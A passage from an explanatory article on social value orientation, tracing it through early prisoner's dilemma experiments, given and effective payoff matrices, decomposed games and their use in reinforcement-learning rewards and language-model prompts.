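# Social value orientation in artificial agents and its roots in the prisoner's dilemma experiments

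## The prisoner's dilemma and the idea of a social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) is a person's preference among ways of dividing outcomes, such as money or points, between themselves and others. For example, one person might give up a little so that a stranger gains a lot, while another might give up the same amount to stay ahead of the stranger. Social psychologists began studying these preferences in the late 1960s. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) traces their interest partly to early experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two players and two moves. People in these experiments kept fairly consistently to their own way of playing, some cooperative and some selfish. AI researchers have since used SVO to predict how human drivers will behave around automated cars, and have built it into the rewards of learning agents and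 the prompts of language models.

### The game

Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the points each player receives, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5 (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 (reward) for mutual cooperation, P = 1 (punishment) for mutual defection and S = 0 (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Other values also define a prisoner's dilemma, as long as T > R > P > S.

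If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. A player needs to know only their own payoffs to see this. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3 each.

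The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom can confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), both prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare. The argument for confessing depends on this assumption, because if the prisoners cared enough about each other, the prison terms would no longer measure what each of them wants.

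Repetition also changes the argument, and how it does so depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If they know the game will last exactly ten rounds, both have reason to defect in the tenth, because nothing comes after it. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they have reason to defect there too, and so on back to the first. Real players do not behave this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

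When there is always some probability *p* of another round, the players have no last round to reason back from. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Defecting once against this partner brings 5 points instead of 3. In the next round the partner defects in return, and a player who has gone back to cooperating gets 0 instead of 3. The player loses those 3 points only if the next round takes place, so a single defection raises the player's expected total only when *p* is below two-thirds. Defecting for good raises it only when *p* is below one-half. Above two-thirds, an entirely selfish player does best by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, so cooperation in a repeated game is poor evidence of goodwill.

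The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players prefer 3 points each to 1 point each, but each would most like to be the only defector. Van Lange (2013) gives a definition of a social dilemma that extends this structure to larger groups. Under this definition, every participant has a non-cooperative option that gives them the best outcome whatever the others choose, but all end up worse off if all choose it. He warns that the definition leaves out some other situations in which private and collective interests conflict.

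### Four orientations

Removing the second player's move leaves one person to choose among four ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger.

| Option | Points to self | Points to stranger | Who prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | Individualist |
| B | 9 | 9 | Prosocial |
| C | 4 | 12 | Altruist |
| D | 8 | 0 | Competitor |

The individualist takes A because it gives the most to self, and ignores the 5 points that go to the stranger. The prosocial gives up 1 point to choose B, which has both the largest total and an equal split. The altruist considers only the stranger's points. The competitor chooses D, even though it is worse than A for both people, because it gives a lead of 8 points instead of 5. Researchers often express the same information as a single angle, where 0° means concern for self only, 45° means equal concern for both people, and 90° means concern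 for the other only. Negative angles mean wanting the other to get less.

These types are idealisations and are not equally common. Van Lange and colleagues cite an allocation experiment in which almost no participants were altruists, defined as people who gave no weight to their own outcome and substantial weight to the other's. They add that strangers in a laboratory have little reason to feel attachment or sympathy, so the result does not show that altruism is rare in general. They also list aggression, the wish to reduce the other's outcome for its own sake, as an orientation, though they suspect that it arises mostly in response to others' behaviour.

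The term "prosocial" covers both wanting the largest total and wanting equality, which can favor different options. Option B satisfies both wishes, so choosing it doesn't show which one a person has. The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Given and effective matrices

In 1978, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut connected how someone would divide points to how they would play a game, as part of what they called interdependence theory. They distinguished the given matrix, which contains the payoffs set by the situation, from the effective matrix, which contains those payoffs as a player values them after taking the other player's outcomes into account. In a passage that Borden (1983) quotes in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, they describe the effective matrix as the set of contingencies "operative at the time the behavior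 occurs". People act on the effective matrix, and a social value orientation is one kind of rule for transforming the given matrix into the effective one.

The next table shows how much the rule can change the value of each result in the example game. It gives the value to one player, first as the game pays it, then for a player who adds the other's payoff to their own, and then for a player who subtracts the other's payoff.

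| Result for this player | Given payoff | Own plus other's | Own minus other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperates, other defects | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Defects, other cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For a player who adds the other player's payoff to their own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears. In the textbook chapter *Social Exchange Theory*, Griffin makes the same change to a game between two murder suspects, with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, and silence becomes the better choice for both.

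A competitor, who subtracts the other player's payoff from their own, should still defect, because defecting yields 5 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 0 rather than −5 against a defector. But mutual defection is now worth exactly as much to them as mutual cooperation, since neither outcome puts a player ahead. The competitor therefore has no dilemma either, because they have nothing to regret when both defect. An individualist does regret mutual defection but still defects, so an observer can't tell from a single defection whether a player is a competitor or an individualist.

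Griffin asks whether the transformations are testable or "just shotgun attempts to salvage faulty hypotheses". Players in experiments were less selfish than the theory had predicted, and Kelley and Thibaut responded by supposing that the players had mentally altered the payoffs. Griffin's worry is serious because somebody can construct an effective matrix after the fact that makes almost any choice look sensible. The idea is useful only if a researcher measures the orientation in one task and then predicts behaviour in another.

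Borden, who was studying couples who lived together, had a different doubt. He argued that long-term partners may have no separate "given" preferences left to transform, because each has already absorbed the other's preferences. People outside the laboratory also rarely know each other's payoffs. He traced the problem to the concept's origin in artificial games, where an experimenter fixes the payoffs and shows them to everyone. This is a real objection for couples, but it is much weaker against using the concept for software agents, whose given payoffs a programmer fixes in advance.

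### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. The reward is usually the game's score, which corresponds to the given matrix, but a designer can substitute a different number. If the agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma is its own points plus the other player's, it receives 6 for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting on a cooperator, so learning favours cooperation. The designer has written the effective matrix directly into the reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) draw this parallel in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, where they combine the game's score with a second term for the agent's orientation. A psychologist has to infer a person's effective matrix from their choices, whereas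 a designer sets the agent's but cannot be sure what behaviour the agent will learn from it.

That uncertainty grows in sequential social dilemmas, games that run over many time steps and in which cooperating means carrying out a course of behaviour. In Cleanup, one of the two games that McKee and colleagues use, five agents earn a point for each apple they collect in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing. An agent must leave the orchard to clean the river, so each does better in the short run if another agent goes. There is no single "cooperate" action. An agent has to discover that cleaning is possible, that it leads to more apples some time later, and when to go back and pick them. The game also has no table of T, R, P and S, so a researcher can only compare what different courses of behaviour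 earn. An agent may therefore fail to cooperate because its reward favours selfishness or because it never learned how to cooperate, and the score alone may not reveal which.

### Preference, strategy and expectation

An orientation is a preference among outcomes. A strategy is a rule for choosing moves, often based on earlier moves, and an expectation is a belief about what the other player will do. Writers on cooperation often conflate the three, partly because they can all produce the same move. A prosocial and an individualist, for example, may both adopt the strategy of tit-for-tat for different reasons. Kelley and Thibaut distinguished a change in how a person values outcomes from a "sequential" transformation, in which people adopt a policy for varying their choices over successive occasions. Borden's example is a couple who take turns cleaning their apartment.

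In an experiment described by Van Lange and colleagues, Kuhlman and Marshello (1975) held the partner's strategy fixed and compared players with different preferences. Individualists cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner, which the arithmetic above shows is in a selfish player's interest, but competitors tended not to. In the example game, ten rounds of defection against tit-for-tat earn the player 14 points and the partner 9, while ten rounds of cooperation earn each of them 30. Defecting would be a mistake for a player who wanted only points, but it makes sense for a competitor, who gives up 16 points to finish 5 ahead.

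The effect of expectation is harder to isolate. Prosocials adjust their cooperation to the other player, which they would not do if they cared only about the sum of the payoffs, since cooperating would then be their better move whatever the other did. In a study by Van Lange (1999), each player held four chips that were worth more to the other player than to themselves. When participants learned how many chips the other had already given away, 64 per cent of prosocials gave exactly the same number, against 33 per cent of individualists and 17 per cent of competitors. When both players chose at the same time, 79.6 per cent of prosocials gave the number they expected to receive, compared with 58.4 and 45.4 per cent for the other two groups. The second result is weaker evidence that expectation affects giving, because people who meant to give little may have said that they expected little.

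Van Lange and colleagues interpret the matching as a sign that prosocials want equality as well as a large total. The example game supports this interpretation. If a player values each outcome at the sum of the two payoffs minus the gap between them, mutual cooperation is worth 6, mutual defection 2, and either mixed result 0. Neither move then dominates, because the best reply to cooperation is cooperation and the best reply to defection is defection. A player with this preference has to predict the other's move before choosing, and two prosocials with the same preferences could end up at 6 or at 2 depending on what each believed about the other. Researchers have therefore also studied trust separately, and in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange pooled 212 effect sizes on its relation to cooperation.

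Experimenters can also change a player's preference while holding their expectation fixed. In another experiment that Van Lange and colleagues report, Batson and Ahmad (2001) fixed the expectation by telling participants that the other player had already defected. Fewer than 5 per cent normally cooperate in that position. But 45 per cent cooperated among participants who had read that the other player's partner had just left her and had tried to imagine how she felt. The payoffs and the other player's move were the same, which suggests that a person's orientation can shift depending on who the other player is.

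In a reinforcement-learning agent, the designer sets the preference through the reward, and training produces the strategy. The agent need not have any explicit expectation, but its responses to others will reflect the partners it trained with.

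## What people did in the first prisoner's dilemma experiments

In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation in California, asked two people to play the same game a hundred times, with two possible moves for each player. The mathematician Albert Tucker later named the game the prisoner's dilemma and supplied the story of the prisoners. Flood and Dresher wanted to test whether people would play the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only such pair is mutual defection. Because mutual defection pays much less than cooperation, they expected the theory to predict people's choices poorly.

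### A hundred rounds at RAND

The players were the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. They could communicate only through their moves, and they played for pennies. Alchian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defecting is the dominant strategy for both men, but mutual cooperation pays Williams twice what it pays Alchian. Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents if both had always defected, while constant cooperation would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) reports that Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65 cents.

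Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* adds that the first player cooperated 68 times and the second 78 times, but it identifies them only by number. In a story by the economist Barkley Rosser, which Econlib (2013) reprints, the mathematician tried cooperating first and Alchian was slow to follow, which is consistent with Williams being the second player. Together with the earnings, the counts show that both men cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. Alchian defected alone in 18 rounds and Williams in 8.

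Each man kept a log of comments. Alchian at first expected mutual defection, but the two started to cooperate after about ten rounds. Alchian still defected at regular intervals because he resented Williams's larger payoff. Williams responded by defecting on the next move, and in his log he called Alchian "a shady character". They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

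Alchian and Williams would each have earned 60 cents if both had cooperated in 80 rounds and Alchian alone had defected in the other 20. Alchian did defect alone 18 times, but Williams's retaliation prevented an even split. Those defections are also consistent with simply wanting more money. Alchian's resentment suggests that he was comparing himself with Williams, but he could have felt it whether he wanted to earn as much as Williams or more.

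John Nash, who was visiting RAND at the time, objected to the experiment as a test of his equilibrium. He argued that Flood and Dresher had run one test of a single long game rather than a hundred separate tests. A strategy in that game is a complete plan for all hundred rounds, including responses to the other player's moves. One such plan is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every remaining round. If both men follow it, they cooperate throughout. Alchian can gain at most half a cent by departing from it, by defecting in round 100, and Williams can gain at most one cent. This pair of plans is therefore very nearly an equilibrium, and Nash noted that it becomes a real one if the players do not know when the game will stop. He thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back properly from the last. He was surprised by how much money the two men had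 failed to collect.

Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comments but kept their own interpretation, which was that players tend to split the difference rather than choose equilibrium strategies. Flood developed this idea in *Some Experimental Games* (1958), which reports six experiments and applies the same principle to bargaining over a used car.

Nash's objection to the design was right. Cooperation in the first 98 rounds is compatible with pure self-interest, so it is not evidence against his theory or for the players' goodwill. His objection loses its force only in the last round, when both men defected. The experiment also had only one pair of players, which is too few to establish how people in general behave.

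Nash and three colleagues soon ran their own experiments, and Roth quotes two pieces of advice from their report. Experimenters should not keep the same players together, because the players will treat a series of games as one larger game. They should also prefer unequal games, which have no obviously fair solution. Roth takes the second as a sign that players sometimes care about fairness in ways the experimenter cannot fully control, so that they play a different game from the one the experimenter intended. Kelley and Thibaut later called the intended game the given matrix and the game actually played the effective matrix. Alchian's complaints suggest that players still compare their payoffs in an unequal game, and that the inequality may even prompt complaints.

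### Why early experiments disagreed

In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa predicted that people who played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly would come to cooperate without an explicit agreement, because each would know that the other could retaliate. The first psychological experiments contradicted this prediction. Scodel, Minas and colleagues (1959), in *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games*, found little cooperation. Colman (1979), in *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, uses the term "lock-in" for the pattern in which pairs settle into long runs of mutual defection. Such a run is hard to leave because a player who tries cooperating gets the lowest payoff, S, until the other player also cooperates.

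Colman says that Flood had already reported this lock-in on mutual defection as the usual result. The game between Alchian and Williams does not fit, since both players defected in only 14 rounds and both cooperated in 60.

Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, obtained more cooperation and argued that Luce and Raiffa might have been right after all. He attributed the contradictory results to differences in technique, which he traced to the different interests of economists and psychologists. Roth mentions that the two fields came to differ over payment, with economists usually letting participants' choices determine how much money they earn. But payment cannot be the whole explanation, because some psychologists also paid their participants and still found that cooperation depended heavily on other details of the procedure.

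In experiments published in 1958 and 1960, the psychologist Morton Deutsch gave all players the same matrix but told some to be cooperative, some to be individualistic and some to be competitive. Players told to be cooperative cooperated most and those told to be competitive cooperated least, which is the order one would expect from the effective matrix.

Deutsch's results show how an orientation can affect behaviour, but not how many people hold each orientation without being instructed to. An instruction can also change what players expect from each other. A player told to be cooperative may assume that the other player was told the same, and may cooperate partly because they expect cooperation in return. The same ambiguity arises when a researcher tells a language model which orientation to act on.

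Keiffer and Deutsch used a neutral version of the instructions in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*. In 1967, they told participants to "make as much money as you can" in any way they liked, and avoided the words "game", "opponent" and "partner", which might have suggested a cooperative or competitive attitude.

Their experiment also showed how much people's choices depended on the other player's behavior. The 192 participants, from a teachers' college and an actors' union in New York, believed they were playing other people, but for most of the session they faced a fixed program that always cooperated, played tit-for-tat, or always defected. In most versions of the game, people cooperated most with the tit-for-tat program. They often exploited the program that always cooperated, and they cooperated less and less with the one that always defected.

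Keiffer and Deutsch asked participants before each round what they expected the other to do. This let them calculate how often people defected while expecting cooperation. Such defections did not come from distrust, and a player who wanted equal payoffs would have no reason to make them. In most versions of the game, they were most common against the program that always cooperated. However, experience with one program affected play against the next, even when participants thought they had a new partner, so Keiffer and Deutsch analysed only the first 30 rounds. This left only six cases for each combination of program and game.

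### Rapoport and Chammah's 300 rounds

In 1965 Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published the most detailed of the early studies. They had pairs of players repeat the game 300 times and used several matrices to see how the payoffs affected the players' choices.

A matrix for repeated play must satisfy T > R > P > S and also, according to the teaching site EconPort, T + S < 2R. Otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns to exploit each other as by cooperating every time. In the previous section's example, T + S is 5 and 2R is 6, so steady cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, while taking turns earns an average of 2.5. If T were 8, taking turns would earn each player an average of 4. Two players who agreed to take turns for this reason would be cooperating in the ordinary sense, but an experimenter counting cooperative moves would record a cooperation rate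 of 50 per cent.

Payoffs can meet both conditions and still differ greatly in how much they encourage cooperation. In a later essay, Rapoport used the payoffs T = 10, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −10. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection by 2 points, as in the example game, but defecting on a cooperator gains 9 points instead of 2. One rough way to compare matrices is to divide the advantage of mutual cooperation, R − P, by the difference between the best and worst payoffs, T − S.

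| Game | T | R | P | S | (R − P) ÷ (T − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example game | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Flood and Dresher, Alchian's payoffs | 1 | ½ | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Flood and Dresher, Williams's payoffs | 2 | 1 | ½ | −1 | 0.17 |
| Rapoport's essay | 10 | 1 | −1 | −10 | 0.10 |

Rapoport, Chammah and their colleague Carol Orwant summarised the effect of payoffs in 1964, and Keiffer and Deutsch repeat their findings. People cooperate more as R rises, and less as either T or P rises. This is evidence that players respond sensibly to incentives, but we can't infer their orientation from it. A selfish player does best to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner only if the chance of another round is above two-thirds in the example game, or above 82 per cent with the payoffs in Rapoport's essay. Prosocial players also have less reason to cooperate under Rapoport's payoffs if they think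 the other player might defect. Individualists and prosocials could therefore both cooperate less under those payoffs.

Rapoport and Chammah were the first to track how cooperation changes over hundreds of rounds. Colman describes three phases. Slightly more than half of the choices in the first round were cooperative, and the proportion then fell quickly. It began to climb slowly somewhere between rounds 50 and 150, and by round 300 it was usually above one half again.

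Colman suggests that players may have cooperated at first out of goodwill, or because they did not yet understand the game. Cooperation may then have fallen because they lost trust, became more competitive or finally understood the payoff matrix. He finds the recovery easier to interpret and sees it as the unspoken agreement that Luce and Raiffa had predicted. However, two individualists could keep such an agreement as well as two prosocials could.

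The two members of a pair also came to behave alike. One-sided defection became rarer as the game went on, and most pairs settled into either steady cooperation or steady defection and seldom left it. The average cooperation rate can therefore hide differences between pairs. If five pairs always cooperate and five always defect, the rate is 50 per cent, although nobody cooperates half the time. A rising average may mean that a few pairs have switched from defection to cooperation, rather than that everyone has become a little more cooperative.

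This likeness makes it harder to infer a player's character from their moves. A prosocial player who answers defection with defection will end up with almost the same record as a competitor they play against. It also creates a statistical problem, because the choices of two people in a pair are not independent. Three hundred rounds from one pair contain much less information than single choices from 300 people who never meet. Keiffer and Deutsch therefore left out the rounds in which real participants had played each other.

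Rapoport and Chammah attributed the likeness to imitation. O'Grady, in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1970), argued that imitation could not account for how people played against programmed partners. Keiffer and Deutsch's results support him, since people who merely copied their partner would have cooperated with the program that always cooperated. O'Grady proposed that players act on their impression of the other player. In his account, they see someone who always cooperates as a martyr they can exploit, and someone who cooperates only in return as worth cooperating with.

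He tested the idea on 120 people over 150 rounds. They cooperated more with a partner whose moves depended on theirs, and their impressions of the partner, which they rated after round 30, matched the partner's strategy. But the mathematical model he had built from the theory failed to predict their choices. His experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that impressions matter than to his account of how they turn into moves.

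More than fifty years after the original study, Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018), in *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, ran 300 rounds without breaks on computers in the United Kingdom. Cooperation declined only in the last few rounds. The early fall that Rapoport and Chammah found therefore does not always occur when people play this game for a long time. It may have depended on their procedure, payoffs or participants, but we cannot tell which from this replication because it changed several things at once.

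One of their findings that did recur was that pairs of men cooperated much more than pairs of women, almost twice as often in the original study. In *A cross‐national analysis of sex differences in prisoner's dilemma games*, Dorrough and Glöckner (2019) had 2,429 people in 12 countries play a single round for money. Women again cooperated less, but their lower expectations of their partners could explain the difference. In other data on the game, women cooperated more, by about 4 percentage points. The early results therefore don't show that men are more prosocial. Over 300 rounds, a small difference in expectations could grow into a large difference in behaviour, because each defection gives the other player a reason to defect as well.

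### The search for a human baseline

Researchers who compare a language model's cooperation with people's need a human cooperation rate, and a single game can supply several. Alchian and Williams cooperated in 73 per cent of their choices overall, in every choice from round 83 to round 98, and in neither choice in round 100. Their overall rate reflects repeated dealings with a particular partner, while a first-round or one-shot rate shows what people do before anyone has had a chance to respond.

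Some people cooperate even in one-shot games, where the other player has no chance to retaliate. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, found that people cooperated more in ten-round games than in one-shot games. The payoffs were T = 1,000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0. A theory by the economist David Kreps and his colleagues explains why selfish players might cooperate even when they know which round is the last. If a player thinks the other may be a conditional cooperator, who cooperates as long as the other does, the player can gain by cooperating early so that the cooperation continues. In a two-round game with these payoffs, if other selfish players cooperate in the first round, a selfish player will do so too when the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is at least 200/650, or about 31 per cent. In longer games, a much smaller chance can be enough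 to produce some early cooperation.

Cooper and colleagues could not explain their results solely by self-interested players protecting a reputation. That theory predicts no cooperation in one-shot games, but some participants cooperated in them, and in the ten-round games cooperation fell more slowly than the theory predicts. The researchers estimated that 12 to 13 per cent of their participants were altruists, meaning people who get some additional satisfaction from cooperating. Such altruism could explain the cooperation in one-shot games but could not by itself explain how often people cooperated in the repeated ones.

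When players do not know which round will be the last, self-interest can sustain cooperation indefinitely. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports, however, that cooperation is hard to establish even among experienced players. Earlier experiments had shown that cooperation is more common when the payoffs and the chance of another round make it an equilibrium, but that players still cooperate less than they could. Across experiments of this kind, cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains worthwhile for a player who is quite unsure what the other will do, so the rates depend at least as much on the game as on the people playing it.

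The way an experimenter displays the payoffs also affects how much people cooperate. In a game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the experimenter can describe cooperating as giving the other player 3 points and defecting as keeping 1 point for oneself. The experimenter can also say that cooperating earns 2 points for oneself and 1 for the other player, while defecting earns 3 for oneself and takes 2 from the other player. Adding up the points from both players' choices gives the same matrix in each case. The psychologist Dean Pruitt compared several such displays in 1965 and found that two produced more cooperation than the ordinary matrix and one produced less. In one of Keiffer and Deutsch's versions, a new display reversed the effect of the partner's strategy, so that people cooperated most with the program that always cooperated.

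A fixed preference over final payoffs cannot explain these differences, because the final payoffs are identical. The display changes either what people want or how they interpret the other player's moves, and Pruitt suggested both possibilities.

Colman had 80 people play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, presented as an abstract matrix, a matrix with money to win, a matrix with money to avoid losing, or a realistic story with the same structure. People cooperated least in the story. Cooperation rose over time only among those who were trying not to lose money. Colman also asked participants how satisfied they were with each result and compared their answers with their payoffs in the game, which is a simple check on whether people valued the points as the experimenter assumed.

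There is therefore no single human cooperation rate to compare with a machine's. A fair comparison would have to use the same payoffs, number of rounds, instructions, display and kind of partner, and even then it would cover only one group of people. The early rates are useful mainly for predicting the direction of a change, such as less cooperation when the temptation payoff T rises.

### Motives behind the same move

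Even matching the cooperation rate perfectly would not explain why people cooperated. Cooper and colleagues represent altruism as a bonus that a player receives for cooperating, whatever the other player does. With their payoffs, cooperating is always the better move if the bonus is above 350 points, and never if it is below 200. Between these values, a player should cooperate only if they think the other is likely enough to cooperate, which for a bonus of 275 means a chance above one half.

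A player who gets no pleasure from the act itself but gives some weight to each point the other player earns, relative to their own, would behave in the same way. They should always defect if that weight is below 0.25, always cooperate if it is above about 0.54, and otherwise do whatever they expect the other player to do. An experimenter who sees only the choices in this game cannot tell whether a player cares about the stranger's earnings or about having done the right thing.

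Defection is also hard to interpret. Rapoport distinguishes being trustworthy (keeping an agreement) from being trusting (believing that the other player will keep it). A player who is trustworthy but not trusting may defect in self-defence rather than to take advantage of the other player. Some choices may also be mistakes. Even when people know that the computer they are playing against will cooperate until they defect and then never cooperate again, most make choices that cost them money.

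Other measures of generosity predict cooperation only in some games. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. People who give more in this game also cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when selfish players have no good reason to cooperate. When selfish players do have a good reason, they and generous players cooperate at similar rates.

It is hard to tell from these payoffs why a player cooperates, because the choice has several effects at once. In the example game, a player who cooperates with a cooperator instead of defecting gives up 2 points, gives the other player 3, raises their total by 1 and closes a gap of 5 between their scores. To find out which of these effects the player cares about, psychologists had to build games in which the four did not all change together.

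## Separating the motives behind a choice

Suppose the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting instead of cooperating gives a player 1 more point and leaves the other with 3 fewer. One person might defect to get the extra point and another to finish ahead. A third might be willing to cooperate but expect the other player to defect, and so defect to avoid getting nothing while the other gets 4.

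*The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Hartman, 1972) lists five possible motives for defecting. A player may want to earn as much as possible, to beat the other player, to reduce the other's payoff for its own sake, to avoid risk, or to push the other player into cooperating later. The paper lists only one motive for cooperating, to raise the players' combined payoff. But people also cooperate to keep a partner cooperating or because they think it is right.

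Hartman doubted that players could explain their motives, because they often do not know them or cannot put them into words. But their answers can still be informative. He describes a study by Sampson and Kardush in which children at a summer camp played for candy and then gave reasons for their choices. Among the white children, older girls cooperated less than younger ones. But only 14 per cent of the older girls' reasons were competitive, compared with 33 per cent of the younger girls' reasons. Risk accounted for 71 per cent of the older girls' reasons and 22 per cent of the younger girls'. An experimenter who saw only the moves might have concluded that girls become more competitive as they grow up.

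Hartman's own solution was a larger game with six options, designed so that each motive would lead to a different choice. The option that pays best whatever the other player does is also the safest, so he had to split it into two to separate the wish to earn more from the wish to avoid risk. Women chose the option with the highest payoff for themselves more often against exploitative programs than against accommodating ones. Men's use of it also depended on whether the program responded to their moves. The motives behind defection therefore seem to vary with the partner. But with six options for each player, the game has 36 possible results, and players still have to guess what the other will do.

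### Decomposed games

A decomposed game is simpler because each option gives each person a fixed number of points, whatever the other chooses. Here are two ways to present the game above.

| Display | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to me, 3 to you | 1 to me, 0 to you |
| Second | 3 to me, 0 to you | 4 to me, 3 taken from you |

When two people play, each gets what they gave themselves plus what the other gave them. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 points in both displays. In the first, the defector keeps 1 point and receives 3 from the cooperator, while in the second, the defector takes all 4 and receives none. In both displays, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing.

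An experimenter can present a prisoner's dilemma in this way only if the gain from defecting is the same whatever the other player does, so T − R must equal P − S. The game in the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, does not meet this condition because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

A game that passes the test has any number of equivalent displays. The experimenter turns the first display into the second by adding 3 to "me" and subtracting 3 from "you" in both options. In both displays, cooperating gives the player 1 point less than defecting and gives the other 3 points more. A player who values each of the other's points at a fixed fraction of one of their own should therefore cooperate in every display if that fraction is above one-third, and defect in every display if it is below. A competitor should always defect.

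Experimenters can also let only one person choose, as in the first section's example with four ways of dividing points, so that the chooser has no reason to fear exploitation.

### When equivalent displays change behaviour

Pruitt compared three equivalent displays of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 18, 12, 6 and 0. The table shows the displays, which Hartman reproduces.

| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperation compared with the matrix |
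|---|---|---|
| 6 to me, 6 to you | 12 to me, 6 taken from you | Lower |
| 0 to me, 12 to you | 6 to me, 0 to you | Higher |
| 6 taken from me, 18 to you | 0 to me, 6 to you | Higher |

The differences grew as people played. According to Keiffer and Deutsch, cooperation fell fairly quickly in the least cooperative display. In a second display it rose steeply and stayed high, and in the third it reached the same level more slowly.

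No theory based on final payoffs alone can explain these differences. That includes Kelley and Thibaut's, if the effective matrix depends only on the given matrix. People must also be responding to something else, such as who provides the points.

The first of Pruitt's displays is evidence against the idea that people want each option to be fair in itself. Cooperating in it gives each person 6 points, while defecting gives the chooser 12 and takes 6 from the other. A person looking for a fair option should have found cooperation more attractive in this display than in the others, yet it was least common there. Hartman was also surprised by how little people cooperated.

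Colman reports another explanation, from Pruitt and Kimmel. In the two displays that increased cooperation, a player's best result comes from the other player's cooperation, so the display may remind players how much they depend on each other. Later experiments partly support this, since players using such displays were especially quick to return cooperation and slow to retaliate against defection.

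Tedeschi, Schlenker and Bonoma suggested that decomposed games hide opportunities to exploit the other player and make the situation look more like an exchange of favours. Pincus and Bixenstine (1977) tested whether the effect comes from what a display hides or from what it reveals. They gave some people a decomposed game alone and others the same game alongside the full matrix, which left nothing hidden. Their results suggested that decomposed games change behaviour by revealing information that people do not easily see in the matrix.

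Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment shows that the effect of a display also depends on the partner. The table gives the average number of times people cooperated in 30 rounds, with gains and losses in cents.

| Display | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 17.2 | 21.7 |
| Cooperate: 0 to me, 10 to you. Defect: 10 to me, 20 taken from you | 5.7 | 10.0 |
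| Cooperate: 10 taken from me, 20 to you. Defect: 0 to me, 10 taken from you | 8.5 | 17.2 |
| Cooperate: 10 to me, 0 to you. Defect: 20 to me, 30 taken from you | 26.2 | 13.5 |

The last display resembles the one that drew the least cooperation for Pruitt, because players get their gains from their own choices. But when the partner always cooperated, it drew far more cooperation than the other displays, and three of the six people in that group cooperated in all 30 rounds. With a tit-for-tat partner, it drew less cooperation than the matrix did.

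Keiffer and Deutsch suggested that defecting in the last display looks extremely greedy, because it gains the player an extra 10 cents and costs the other person 30. A partner who kept cooperating would make the greed seem out of place, while one who retaliated would make it seem acceptable. They admitted they had no data to support this explanation. It also fits poorly with Pruitt's results, because defecting looks greedy in his least cooperative display too. With so few people in each group, the exact ranking of the displays is uncertain. But participants had worked out the result of every combination of choices before they started, so the differences are unlikely to come from a failure to add up the points.

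### Three motives, several kinds of game

A single decomposed game cannot separate all the motives, because two of them may favour the same option. In *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games* (1968), the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock therefore compared people's choices across several classes of game. They considered three motives: own gain, which drives individualists; joint gain (own points plus the other player's), which drives prosocials; and relative gain (own points minus the other player's), which drives competitors.

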